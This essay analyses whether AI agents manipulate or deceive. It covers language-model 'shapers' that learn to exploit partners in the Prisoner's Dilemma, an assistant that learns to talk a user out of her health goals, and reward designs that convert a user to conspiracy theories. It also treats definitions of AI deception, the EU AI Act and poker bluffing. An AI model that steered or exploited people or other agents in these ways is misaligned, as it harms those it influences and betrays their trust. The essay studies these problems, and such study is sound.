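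Trained shapers are harder to classify. LOLA calculates its partner's next update, which is something like foresight. The shaper that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained makes no such explicit calculation. Training only made it more likely to repeat moves that led to more reward. The shaper had alternatives, could observe the outcomes, and gained when its partner hunted stag, but it is unclear whether it foresaw the effect of its moves. Carroll and colleagues note that the world models of such systems are often implicit and hard to access, though research on their internal workings may help. If intent requires foresight, two shapers could make the same moves and only one would intend to influence its partner.

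A behavioural test might avoid this problem. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. We could test the hunter by giving him a partner who hunts hare whatever he does. If he was hunting stag to win her over, he should go back to hunting hare, which would earn him 1 point instead of 0. A trained shaper might keep hunting stag until it had trained with the new partner. In that case, the training process would be adapting to the partner, and it would be less clear that the finished agent was planning anything.

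*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) lists Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent and argues that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition fails several of them. One is that intent should not depend on success, so a hunter who gives up after five rounds still intended to change his partner's strategy. Another is that an intended result has to be foreseeable but need not be likely, so a hunter can't excuse himself by saying his plan was unlikely to work.

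In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper gained from its partner's cooperation but didn't need the partner to score badly. If somebody had secretly given the partner 3 extra points a round, the shaper would have earned just as much. Under a definition of intent limited to results the agent wants, the shaper therefore intended the cooperation but not the partner's loss, which was a side effect. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), warns that such a narrow definition can excuse unacceptable outcomes. In criminal law, oblique intent covers results that someone foresees as virtually certain without aiming at them. The paper's version can be applied without knowing the system's utility function, but it would still matter whether the shaper foresaw its partner's loss.

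Carroll and colleagues think a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent might include too much. While exploring, a system might try a move once that happens to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. Calling that manipulation seems wrong if the system never repeats it.

### Influence in plain sight

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, a person who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded, while one who knows and doesn't agree is being coerced. An open guilt trip therefore couldn't count as manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives another example, a subscription that is exhausting to cancel, where customers often know what the company is doing to them. He also objects on moral grounds that if exposing manipulation turns it into something else, people may conclude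 that victims should learn to spot it, when it would be better to regulate the manipulators.

The shaper's partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma differs from these customers. Its prompt gave both players' previous moves, so the shaper concealed none of its behaviour, but the prompt didn't reveal that training had selected the shaper's moves for their effect on the partner's learning. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, discuss a definition of subliminal techniques that separates three things a person may not know about: the attempt to influence them, how the influence works, and its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. Useful disclosure would presumably have to cover all three. The table shows what this could mean for the shaper.

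| What the partner learns | What the disclosure would say |
|---|---|
| That it faces a machine | The other player is an AI system. |
| The attempt | Its training selected its moves for their effect on what you learn. |
| The method | It will cooperate until you do so reliably, then gradually stop. |
| The effect | You will probably earn about 0.1 points a round, but you could get at least 1 by always defecting. |

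The first line alone gives the partner no reason to play differently. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) argues that telling people they are talking to a machine doesn't stop them from forming an emotional connection with it, and he cites evidence that such labels can even increase trust. In one study he mentions, some users mistook a chatbot for a human even though it had been explicitly identified.

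Full disclosure is difficult because the people responsible for a system may not know what to disclose. Carroll and colleagues point out that even designers don't fully understand what such systems do. Asking users whether they noticed anything doesn't solve the problem, because they may be mistaken or may say yes only because somebody asked. Disclosure also requires a partner that can use the information, and a naive learner that responds only to moves and payoffs can't take a warning into account.

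It is also unclear which kinds of ignorance make an influence covert. Klenk considers the possibility that an influence is covert unless people know how the message was produced. Any influence from generative AI, even a correct and helpful answer, would then count as manipulative unless someone declared its source.

### The four axes applied to two shapers

To measure harm, we have to compare what happened with an alternative. Carroll and colleagues quote a definition on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. For a recommender system, though, the alternative could be random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's system, or no platform at all. In the games that Garcia Segura and colleagues studied, pairs of naive learners provide a convenient comparison.

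| Axis | Naive learner in the Stag Hunt | Shaper in the Stag Hunt | Shaper in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if rewards from all its games count | Yes | Yes |
| Intent, in Ashton's sense | No | Only if it foresees its influence | Only if it foresees its influence |
| Covertness | It makes no attempt to influence | Partner doesn't know of the influence | Partner doesn't know of the influence |
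| Harm | Used for comparison | Partner gains 2.66 a round | Partner loses 0.90 a round |

The two shapers differ only in the last row. A definition based on the first three axes would treat them alike, even though one helped its partner and the other exploited it. Adding harm to the definition separates them, but then no influence that benefits the partner counts as manipulation, not even the lie about the hares.

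### Ways to do without intent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron thinks it is enough for manipulation that someone aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about how. The manipulator need not intend to lead anyone astray, or even be aware of having the aim. This seems to fit the shaper in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose reward took no account of what happened to its partner. But a reckless person could have taken more care. If nothing in the shaper's training taught it to consider its partner's interests, the fault seems to lie with whoever chose the reward.

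Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks neglect her. The gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. If Manne is right, a machine's lack of a conscious plan doesn't rule out manipulation either. Those who think manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulating anyone. Even if she is, the comparison may not help with machines, because Joan's hurt feelings explain what she is really after. A trained agent may have nothing comparable except the reward it learned to pursue, which the program that teaches mathematics also has.

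Klenk drops the requirement of a harmful aim and looks at why the influencer chose a method. In his view, influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective and the method wasn't chosen to reveal reasons to the target. Suppose a shop's software tries several page designs and keeps the one that sells most. The winning design might trick customers, even though the shopkeeper only wanted more sales. This is manipulation on Klenk's account, because nobody chose the design to show customers why they should buy. He also allows that a method's function can take the place of an aim. If a recommender offers the next video because this keeps people watching, its function isn't to reveal reasons, whatever anyone intended.

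Klenk suggests testing for such indifference by asking what the system would have done if its aim had been to reveal reasons. This test gives fairly plausible results for the shapers. A hunter who wanted to show his partner that hunting stag was worthwhile would keep hunting stag, as the shaper did. An agent with the same aim in the Prisoner's Dilemma would not encourage its partner to cooperate and then stop cooperating itself. In Chicken, however, the test seems to clear a shaper that always goes straight of indifference, because going straight is also the plainest way to show the other driver that swerving is wise.

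Klenk himself raises the objection that generative AI might be manipulative by definition, since its training doesn't aim at revealing reasons. The test may avoid this result when a system gives the same answer a reason-revealing system would have given. But we would have to know what that system would have answered, which is much harder for a conversation than for a game with two moves.

In an earlier chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) looks at the person influenced instead. He argues that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello would have just as much reason to complain about how he came to his beliefs. He could complain even if his belief that Desdemona was unfaithful were true. It is difficult to say which explanations are relevant. Someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint also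 acts because of an injustice, but most people would call that coercion.

Other philosophers still require intent for manipulation in the full sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Jessica Pepp and colleagues, who say that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm, who speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. Using these terms avoids attributing a mind to a machine but leaves open whether the usual moral criticism still applies. Either that criticism doesn't require intent, or we need another way to explain what was wrong with how the shaper treated its partner.

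Another option is to call a system manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This puts responsibility on someone who can accept it. But a careful team that didn't foresee what its system would learn could produce the same shaper as a careless team. Only the careless team's shaper would count as manipulative, even though both treat their partners the same way.

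### Functional accounts from animal signalling

Dawkins and Krebs explained animal signals by natural selection, without assuming that the sender has a plan. Training can shape an agent in a similar way, because moves that bring more reward become more common whether or not the agent understands why they work. But Dawkins and Krebs's criterion, benefit to the sender, is too broad to define manipulation in the ethical sense, as the example of the patient stag hunter showed.

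The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave a narrower account in his 2010 book *Signals*. A signal misinforms if it makes a false state of affairs more probable for the receiver, or the true one less probable. It is deceptive if this happens systematically and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Some predatory fireflies imitate the flashes of females of another species and eat the males that respond. The flash makes a mate seem more likely when only a predator is waiting. Under this definition, the flash is deceptive even if the predator has no idea what the male expects.

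This distinguishes the two shapers, because only the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma creates a false expectation at its partner's expense. However, Skyrms's account has trouble with honest but imperfect signals. When an innocent defendant fails the prosecutor's test, the result raises the judge's estimate of guilt from 30% to 50%. This happens systematically and helps the prosecutor. Again, whether it is at the judge's expense depends on what we compare the test with.

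Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, adapt the functional approach to AI systems. The receiver may be a person or another AI. A signal is deceptive if:

1. the receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential benefit;
2. the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes;
3. the receiver's belief does not match the sender's.

To distinguish deception from errors that happen to be useful, they look for signals that become more likely when the sender benefits, recur in similar contexts, and measurably change what the receiver believes and does. On their account, a model that is indifferent to the truth isn't deceiving anyone if it benefits only by coincidence. Klenk could still count its influence as manipulative, because he treats indifference to truth as one form of indifference to revealing reasons.

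Chen and colleagues say that their definition doesn't depend on intention, but its third condition still refers to what the sender believes. For a shaper trained by trial and error, beliefs may be as hard to establish as intentions. The condition can also conflict with their use of Bayesian persuasion, the prosecutor's method, as an example of deception. If the prosecutor knows only the test result, he and the judge will both think that a defendant who fails is 50% likely to be guilty. Their beliefs match, so by the third condition he hasn't deceived her.

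### Intention and effect in EU law

Legislators also have to decide whether intent matters. Carroll and colleagues note that United States law requires intent for market manipulation, while United Kingdom law does not. The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches in its ban on certain manipulative AI practices, which started to apply on 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

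Article 5 covers systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Either kind must have the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A system can therefore meet this part of the test even if nobody intended the distortion. But "purposefully" seems to require intent for manipulative techniques, so it is open to dispute whether the article covers a system that learned them by trial and error. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on the bans, but they are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

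The choice of protected vulnerabilities also matters. A June 2023 draft included known or predicted personality traits. Commenting on that draft, Franklin and colleagues wanted the law to protect a person's whole psychological profile and to cover changes in preferences as well as behaviour. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the final rule in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, and its summary lists neither personality traits nor preferences. The ban on manipulative techniques might therefore have to cover a system that exploited someone's low self-esteem. Krook is concerned about chatbots that gradually worsen a person's mental state. He accepts that the Act covers significant harm that builds up over time, but doubts that it will prevent harm from months of conversations that each seem insignificant.

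The ban protects only people, so a shaper that exploits another language model in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't break it. It is less clear whether the ban applies when a person depends on the steered agent. Suppose a shopper's AI agent buys supplies every week, and a seller's agent slowly trains it to accept higher prices. The shopper bears the loss, but the seller's agent distorted the behaviour of the shopper's agent, not the shopper's own. The wording of Article 5 would not seem to cover this case, even if the loss was significant, unless a court treated the agent's purchases as the shopper's own decisions.

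## Goals the partner would not endorse on reflection

Manipulation could be defined by what the partner would endorse instead of what the steerer intended. Steering would then be manipulative if it led the partner to choices or goals that she would reject if she were well informed and thinking clearly. Suppose a shopper's AI agent slowly learns to pay a seller more. The shopper can complain without knowing what the seller's agent intended, because she would never have agreed to those prices if she had seen what was happening.

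*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, uses a standard of this kind. It accepts people's reliance on a model if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it.

### Semi-ideal conditions

The most exact version of the criterion comes from Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the listener's behaviour further away from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. She is in these conditions if:

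1. she has seen all the available information that is relevant to the choice;
2. she has had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. The conditions are only semi-ideal because she may draw the wrong conclusions from this information, reason badly about it, or run out of time before she has considered everything. Tarsney keeps the standard this modest so that researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and find out what they endorse. Nobody can observe what a perfectly rational version of a person would want, so a company that appealed to that version's wishes could easily substitute its own values.

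The listener has to judge what is appropriate in her actual circumstances, which may not be what she would do if she had all the information. An investor who already knows everything about a company has no reason to pay for research on it, but she might well advise her uninformed self to do so.

Suppose a customer would buy a cheap kettle if a chatbot said nothing, but its advice tends to make her buy an expensive one. The advice is manipulative if, after reading the reviews at leisure, she would rank the expensive kettle below the cheap one. This is true whether or not the chatbot said anything false or had any intentions. It is also true even if she noticed the influence, since Tarsney thinks people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them and still fall for it.

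Under the definition, the surgeon doesn't manipulate Ann by quoting the survival rate, because although this exploits her bias, it leads her to the operation she would endorse. Quoting the rate to Beth is manipulative if she would otherwise have refused the operation.

Under Tarsney's parallel definition for beliefs, the lie about the hares is deceptive if the partner, after seeing the available evidence and having time to think, would endorse believing that there are still hares in the valley. Whether it is also manipulative depends on what she would know under these semi-ideal conditions. If she knew that the other hunter was going after the stag, she would endorse joining him. But his plans aren't on public record, and if she still doubted him, she would endorse hunting hare. The lie would then count as manipulative even though she gained 3 points from it.

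### Why AI might need a stricter standard

Tarsney's definition would cover much ordinary human behaviour. Lawyers claim to be confident of their clients' innocence when they aren't, and a carmaker may advertise its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Tarsney thinks we can tolerate this because we have learned to allow for it, and because people are similar enough in ability that nobody can do much harm with carefully selected truths.

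He argues that neither protection is reliable against AI. A language model can write a different message for each of millions of people, and later models may persuade much better than any human. People may also come to trust AI assistants as blindly as he trusts his navigation app, which could easily send him past a particular restaurant. Strict rules might also be easier to enforce on machines than on people, because regulators could monitor machines more closely.

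In principle, researchers could test a model by comparing what people choose without it, what they choose after hearing from it, and what they endorse after a thorough investigation. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, so other AI systems would have to do most of the checking.

A definition based only on effects also covers mistakes. If a chatbot gives an out-of-date train time and people miss their trains, its statement counts as manipulative under that definition. Berger similarly objects, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, that Tarsney's definition of deception includes comparatively simple and less dangerous forms. Including mistakes is less of a problem for a regulator, who has reason to prevent both errors and tricks, than for someone who wants to know whether the chatbot's maker deserves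 blame.

### From statements to moves

Tarsney defines manipulation only for language, but his definition extends naturally to games. A move is manipulative if it tends to lead the partner to a strategy that, under semi-ideal conditions, she would rank below the one she would otherwise have played.

The extended definition has to count different information as available, because public records don't include a shaper's plans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who knew only the moves so far might endorse cooperating until the shaper stopped cooperating. She would reject it if she also knew what the shaper was going to do, so the information has to include the shaper's strategy. It is also harder to decide what she would "otherwise" have played, because a player has to make some move, whereas a speaker can stay silent. For the language models that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained, pairs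 of naive learners again provide a comparison.

With these two additions, the definition counts the shaper in the Prisoner's Dilemma as manipulative, but not the shaper in the Stag Hunt. It also doesn't count the driver who throws away his steering wheel as manipulative, because once the wheel is gone, his partner would endorse swerving in her actual circumstances, however much she resents them. So a partner can endorse her own choice without endorsing what the steerer did to her options.

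### When steering changes what the partner wants

In all these games, the partner's strategy changes but her payoffs stay the same. People's preferences can change too, so the steerer may alter the standard his partner will judge him by.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her health worries works better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

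Suppose Rosa spends her free evenings at a chess club, and a friend keeps taking her to a choir until her tastes change.

| | Value of chess | Value of choir | Change from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa before | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Rosa after | 3 | 8 | +5 |

Rosa's friend passes if the test is whether she approves afterwards, but fails if it is whether she would have approved beforehand or whether she approves at both times. Adding the two changes gives +3 in favour of the choir, but that rule would let a steerer justify almost any change by making the new taste strong enough.

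More information doesn't settle the matter, because Rosa could know exactly how much she would come to enjoy singing and still not want it, just as someone might refuse a pill that would make them love washing up. A cautious rule would require her approval both before and after the change, but that favours whatever she happens to like first. If she had started in the choir with the second set of tastes, the same rule would have blocked steering her towards chess.

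Defenders of nudges face this difficulty too. They often say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds this test ambiguous when the nudge itself produces people's later preferences. In a passage quoted in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, he adds that people may be happy with, and even grateful for, a nudge they didn't want beforehand.

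Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same indeterminacy in life-changing decisions, where people might be content with whichever option they chose. They think some other measure of welfare might show which option is better, though such different lives may be impossible to compare on one scale.

### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll, Foote and colleagues studied the problem from the designer's side. The usual model of an AI system's task has one fixed reward function, which assigns a value to each action. In their model, the value also depends on the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system can influence. The designer therefore has to decide which version of the person should judge the system's actions, and the researchers compared eight ways to make that choice.

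| Objective | What the system tries to maximise | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The value of each step to the person at that moment | Often rewards changing people's preferences |
| Final reward | The value of every step to the person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The value of every step to the person at the start | Can keep people from changing their minds |
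| Natural shifts reward | The value to the person as they would have become without the system | Can't help people improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without affecting how the person's preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The value of the next step alone | Still allows some harmful influence, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | The value according to one "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
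| ParetoUD | An outcome that no possible version of the person finds worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but once it has converted him, he values each further exposure at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three exposures give a total real-time reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes real-time reward converts him. Maximizing final reward is worse, because the converted Bob approves even of the first exposure, so a single exposure is enough to make converting him worthwhile.

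Optimising for initial reward protects Bob if he starts out sceptical. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it leads the system to keep him one, and even to convert him back if he recovers by chance. Updating the system with his latest preferences may not help, because he may still say he wants more conspiracy theories.

Optimizing initial reward doesn't always keep people as they are, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then value each further step at −10. Optimizing natural shifts reward can lead to the same result, because without the system he would have kept longing to be a poet.

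A myopic system may choose clickbait even though it can't plan to profit from a later change in Bob. A misleading headline gets a click now, and the system ignores the trust it loses.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues classify proposals to correct for people's cognitive biases as forms of privileged reward. Tarsney's criterion seems to belong in that category too, because it gives authority to what a person would endorse with enough information and time. It specifies how designers should inform that person, but not whether they should consult Alice before or after the assistant has influenced her.

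Their own proposal, ParetoUD, first excludes any policy that some possible version of the person would consider worse than inaction. From the remaining policies, it chooses one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This resembles asking Rosa for approval at both times and is just as cautious. The sceptical Bob objects to every exposure, so the system can only leave him alone.

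These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it will fail often. Carroll, Foote and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. But they also point out that changing the story while keeping the mathematics the same can change how people judge the influence, which limits what any formula could achieve. For example, if Rosa's choir were a cult and the numbers stayed the same, most people would think much less of her friend.

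### Natural and legitimate change

One way to judge the friend without choosing between the two Rosas is to ask how she would have changed without him. Her starting point would be a poor comparison for judging harm because, as Carroll and colleagues explain in their earlier paper on manipulation, people change anyway, and some influence on them is welcome, as when a news service corrects their beliefs. Some researchers therefore try to estimate "natural shifts", the changes that would have happened without the system.

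This separates the system's influence from everything else, but it doesn't show whether the influence is good. Bob might have drifted into conspiracy theories by himself, and a system that talked him out of them would then be interfering with his natural development. In the Stag Hunt, two naive learners left alone usually end up hunting hares, so treating the natural outcome as the ideal would rule out the most helpful steering in the game.

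Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* instead focuses on how a change in values comes about. It argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement counts against a system that keeps everyone's preferences as they are.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so the difference must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann suggests that this difference depends on how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it. The third becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps showing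 him videos about it. His case falls somewhere in between, because nobody forced him to watch but he didn't set out to change.

By this standard, Rosa's friend did nothing wrong if she was curious about singing and could have gone back to chess at any time. He did something wrong if he told her that the chess club had closed, even though the numbers in the table are the same in both cases.

Ammann offers control over each step as a starting point, but it is probably not enough. A gambler could raise his stakes a little every week, approve each increase because the last one had changed his tastes, and end up with a life he would have refused at the start. Control at every step may not be necessary either. Someone who joins a silent retreat that lets nobody leave early gives up the ability to stop, but she may have chosen this with full understanding.

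### What a learned partner could endorse

Asking what a learned partner would endorse with more information and time assumes that something in it is able to endorse things. Whether an artificial agent can be wronged is a separate question, and someone who thinks it can't may still want to know whether an influence made it worse by its own standards. There are at least four candidates for those standards, and the table applies them to the language models that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained.

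| Candidate | Partner steered from hare to stag | Partner steered into being exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Approves, with 3.96 points a round instead of 1.30 | Rejects, with 0.10 instead of 1.00 |
| Strategy after further training | Approves if the other player keeps hunting stag | Depends on how it trains and with whom |
| Stated reasons | Probably approves, if it can give any | May reject, if it knows the shaper's strategy |
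| Approval of the person it acts for | Approves, if that person receives the points | Rejects, if that person bears the loss |

Judging by training reward gives the clearest answers. It also avoids Rosa's problem in these games, because the shaper changes its partner's parameters but not the partner's reward function. But a reward function only approximates what the designers wanted. Suppose the shopper's agent earns a point for every order it completes. If a seller trains it to accept any price, the agent loses no points, so by its training reward it has nothing to object to. Tarsney similarly considers an AI's training objective too narrow an account of what could benefit an AI that deceives people.

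Further training is the closest equivalent to giving the partner more time to think. The stag hunter would keep hunting stag if the other player did, but it would learn to hunt hare again if it trained further with players who always hunted hare. That reversal would only show what works against hare hunters, so we couldn't use it to judge whether the original steering was acceptable.

The exploited partner would learn to defect if further training made it try defecting often enough. If it kept training with the same shaper, it might keep cooperating, because that training is how it learned to cooperate. The shaper would then control both the influence on the partner and the test of whether the partner approved of it.

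The partners in these experiments could answer only with a single letter, so they could not give reasons. A more capable model could read the full record of a game and explain whether it would play the same way again. Developers could also ask a copy of the model saved before the steering began, which nobody can do with a person. If the two copies disagreed, the developers would have to choose between them, as with the earlier and the later Rosa.

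A model's stated approval may also be a product of its training. Anthropic hopes its Claude models will endorse the values in the constitution on careful reflection, but it also uses that document to train them. A web page summarising one of its reports, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, describes a test that gave four models the full text 25 times each. Claude Mythos Preview began all 25 answers by saying it endorsed the document, while Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly endorsed it in only 16% of its answers. The page itself refers to a "circularity problem". A low rate is also hard to interpret, because a model that doesn't explicitly endorse the document hasn't necessarily rejected it.

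The last candidate uses the judgement of the person the agent acts for (the "principal", in the constitution's terms) instead of the agent's own. This suits agents that shop or negotiate for someone. A shopper could compare the prices her agent paid with other sellers' prices and say whether she would have agreed to the purchases. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions then apply to a human, as he intended, and she can recognise the loss even if the agent's narrow reward doesn't reflect it.

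This standard gives strange results when the principal has unusual aims. The researchers who trained the exploited partner wanted to find out whether a shaper could exploit it, so they had no reason to object when one did. A fraudster would object if someone steered his sales agent into telling customers the truth. His objection may show that the steering worked against his goals, but not that anyone should have respected them.

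## Bluffing and concealment within agreed rules

Hardly anyone thinks a bluff wrongs a poker player who folds the better hand because of it, and the usual explanation is that she agreed to play a game in which people bluff. Yet the bluff looks like manipulation if the test is whether she would endorse her choice with more information, since she would change her mind if she could see her opponent's cards.

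### How often to bluff

Suppose the pot holds 1 chip and one player may bet 1 more. Only he knows whether his hand is a winning or a losing one. If he bets, his opponent can fold and let him take the pot, or call by putting in 1 chip, in which case the player with the better hand takes all 3 chips. If he doesn't bet, they show their cards and the player with the better hand takes the pot.

He should bluff just often enough that she does equally well by calling and by folding. Let b be the share of his bets that are bluffs. Calling a bluff wins her 2 chips, the pot and his bet, while calling a winning hand loses her 1. On average, calling earns her

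2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1.

Folding earns her nothing, so calling and folding are equally good for her when b is 1/3. If he bluffed more than that, she would call every bet, and if he bluffed less, she would fold every time.

She should call just often enough that he does equally well by bluffing and by giving up a worthless hand. Let c be the share of bets that she calls. A bluff wins him 1 chip if she folds and loses him 1 if she calls, so it earns

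(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c.

Giving up earns him nothing, so the two are equal when c is 1/2.

Suppose he has a winning hand in 50 of every 100 deals. He bets all of those and 25 of the worthless ones, so a third of his 75 bets are bluffs. On average, his winning hands earn him 1.5 chips each and his worthless hands nothing, for a total of 75 chips. If he never bluffed, she would fold to every bet and he would get only 50. His bluffing therefore costs her 25 chips per 100 deals, even though she knows how often he bluffs and responds as well as she can.

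### Whether a bluff deceives anyone

When a player bets, his opponent correctly puts the chance that he has a winning hand at two thirds. Before the bet, she could only have said 50%. It is hard to find a false belief here, and the traditional definition of deception requires one. On that definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), one person deceives another by intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A bluff can meet this definition without being a lie, since people can deceive without making any statement, but it must cause a false belief. It deceives an opponent who becomes convinced that the bluffer has the winning hand, but not one who puts the chance at two thirds and folds.

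A definition that Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023 gives a different answer. They wanted one that depends only on how agents behave, so that it would apply to machines. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about the proposition;
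3. S does not believe the proposition.

T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false. Roughly, S intentionally causes a result if S chose its policy to bring about that result, so S wouldn't mind choosing another policy if the result were guaranteed anyway.

The example is a war game in which S is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. T wants to attack only a weak S, but sees only whether S defends or retreats. A weak S would rather retreat, but cares more about not being attacked. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. Under the definition, a weak S deceives T by defending. T holds back just as it would if it had seen that S was strong, so it falsely believes that S is strong. S defends in order to cause this, since it would retreat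 if T were certain to hold back anyway.

The same reasoning applies in poker when an opponent folds to a bluff. She does what she would have done if she had seen that the bettor had a winning hand, and she would have called if she had seen that his hand was worthless. The bettor also knows what he holds and wants her to fold, so he deceives her.

If she calls the bluff, however, the definition says he hasn't deceived her, even though her estimate was two thirds both times and she may have decided by tossing a coin. The definition also seems to count some honest bets as deception. When he bets a winning hand hoping for a call and she calls, she acts as though his hand were worthless. By this standard, she is wrong about half of all his bets, and he has deceived her each time. Because the definition treats her accurate estimate as a belief that is either true or false, it can't distinguish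 an opponent he has fooled from one who took a reasonable chance and lost.

### Outweighed and defeated objections

Whether or not bluffs deceive, most people don't think a player needs an excuse for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways in which manipulation might be permissible. In one of its examples, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. On one view, this is wrong to some extent, but the lives it saves outweigh the wrong. The interrogator would still have a moral reason to use another method if he had one. On the other view, manipulation is only presumed to be wrong, and circumstances can defeat that presumption. When they do, no wrong remains to be outweighed, and he has no moral reason to look for another method.

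In 2014, Marcia Baron defended the view that manipulation is presumptively wrong, and that even when nothing defeats this presumption, other considerations may outweigh the wrong. The entry suggests that the presumption is defeated for trickery in games and sport, and for playing on an audience's emotions in drama.

Poker fits this suggestion. If bluffing were a wrong that other things outweighed, a player who could win equally well without it would have a fairly strong moral reason to avoid it, since bluffing gets him only a few chips and some fun. But nobody admires a player for winning only with good hands. We need to explain why the presumption fails at the card table when it holds in so many other places.

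### The argument from consent

The most common explanation has four premises:

1. The players know the rules.
2. The rules allow the move.
3. Each player could have declined to play.
4. The stakes stay within the game.

If all four premises are true, a player who folds to a bluff has agreed to the risk and has no grounds for complaint. The first is false for a beginner who thinks that a bet promises a strong hand, and the second for a player whose opponent has an ace up his sleeve. The third is false for a prisoner whose guards make him play, and the fourth for the children of a player who bets the rent money, since he can't consent for them.

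Some Kantian philosophers doubt that anyone can consent to deception, because valid consent requires understanding what one consents to, and a person who understands a particular lie no longer believes it. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, replies that this rules out consent only to a lie that one can identify. Someone can agree to hear one lie in the next five minutes without knowing which statement it will be. Similarly, a poker player can accept that a third of the bets are bluffs without knowing which ones.

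Strudler also describes a case suggesting that consent isn't what makes deception at poker acceptable. Puritanical Paolo thinks lying at poker is wrong. He tells the other players not to lie to him and says he doesn't consent to it. They laugh, and he plays anyway. It still seems acceptable to deceive him. Strudler explains that Paolo has assumed the risk of being deceived. He took it knowingly and voluntarily, and it is fair to impose it on him because the others shouldn't have to change their game to suit him.

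The fairness condition is necessary because people sometimes knowingly take risks that others should have spared them. In Strudler's example, a factory worker named Ida disables a flimsy safety device and injures herself. If her employer could easily have installed a better one, she shouldn't have to bear the whole loss just because she knew the danger. In the poker example, the bettor's position is worth 75 chips per 100 deals and his opponent's only 25. This would be a poor deal for her if he always had the bet, but it is fair if they take turns betting.

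### Deception about the game itself

In 1973, Kathleen Pearson distinguished two kinds of deception in sport. In strategic deception, a player misleads an opponent about her next move, for example by leaning left before she runs right. In definitional deception, someone who has agreed to play a game deliberately does something else while seeming to play it, for example by intentionally breaking the rules. Pearson accepted strategic deception because many sports test the ability to mislead opponents and to see through them. She condemned definitional deception because the other players had agreed to a different activity.

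A bluff is strategic deception, while marking the cards is definitional deception. Both lead the opponent to misjudge her chances, and she may lose more to a bluff. But she can allow for bluffs by calling half the time. That rate is calculated on the assumption that neither player can see the other's cards, so it doesn't protect her if the cards are marked.

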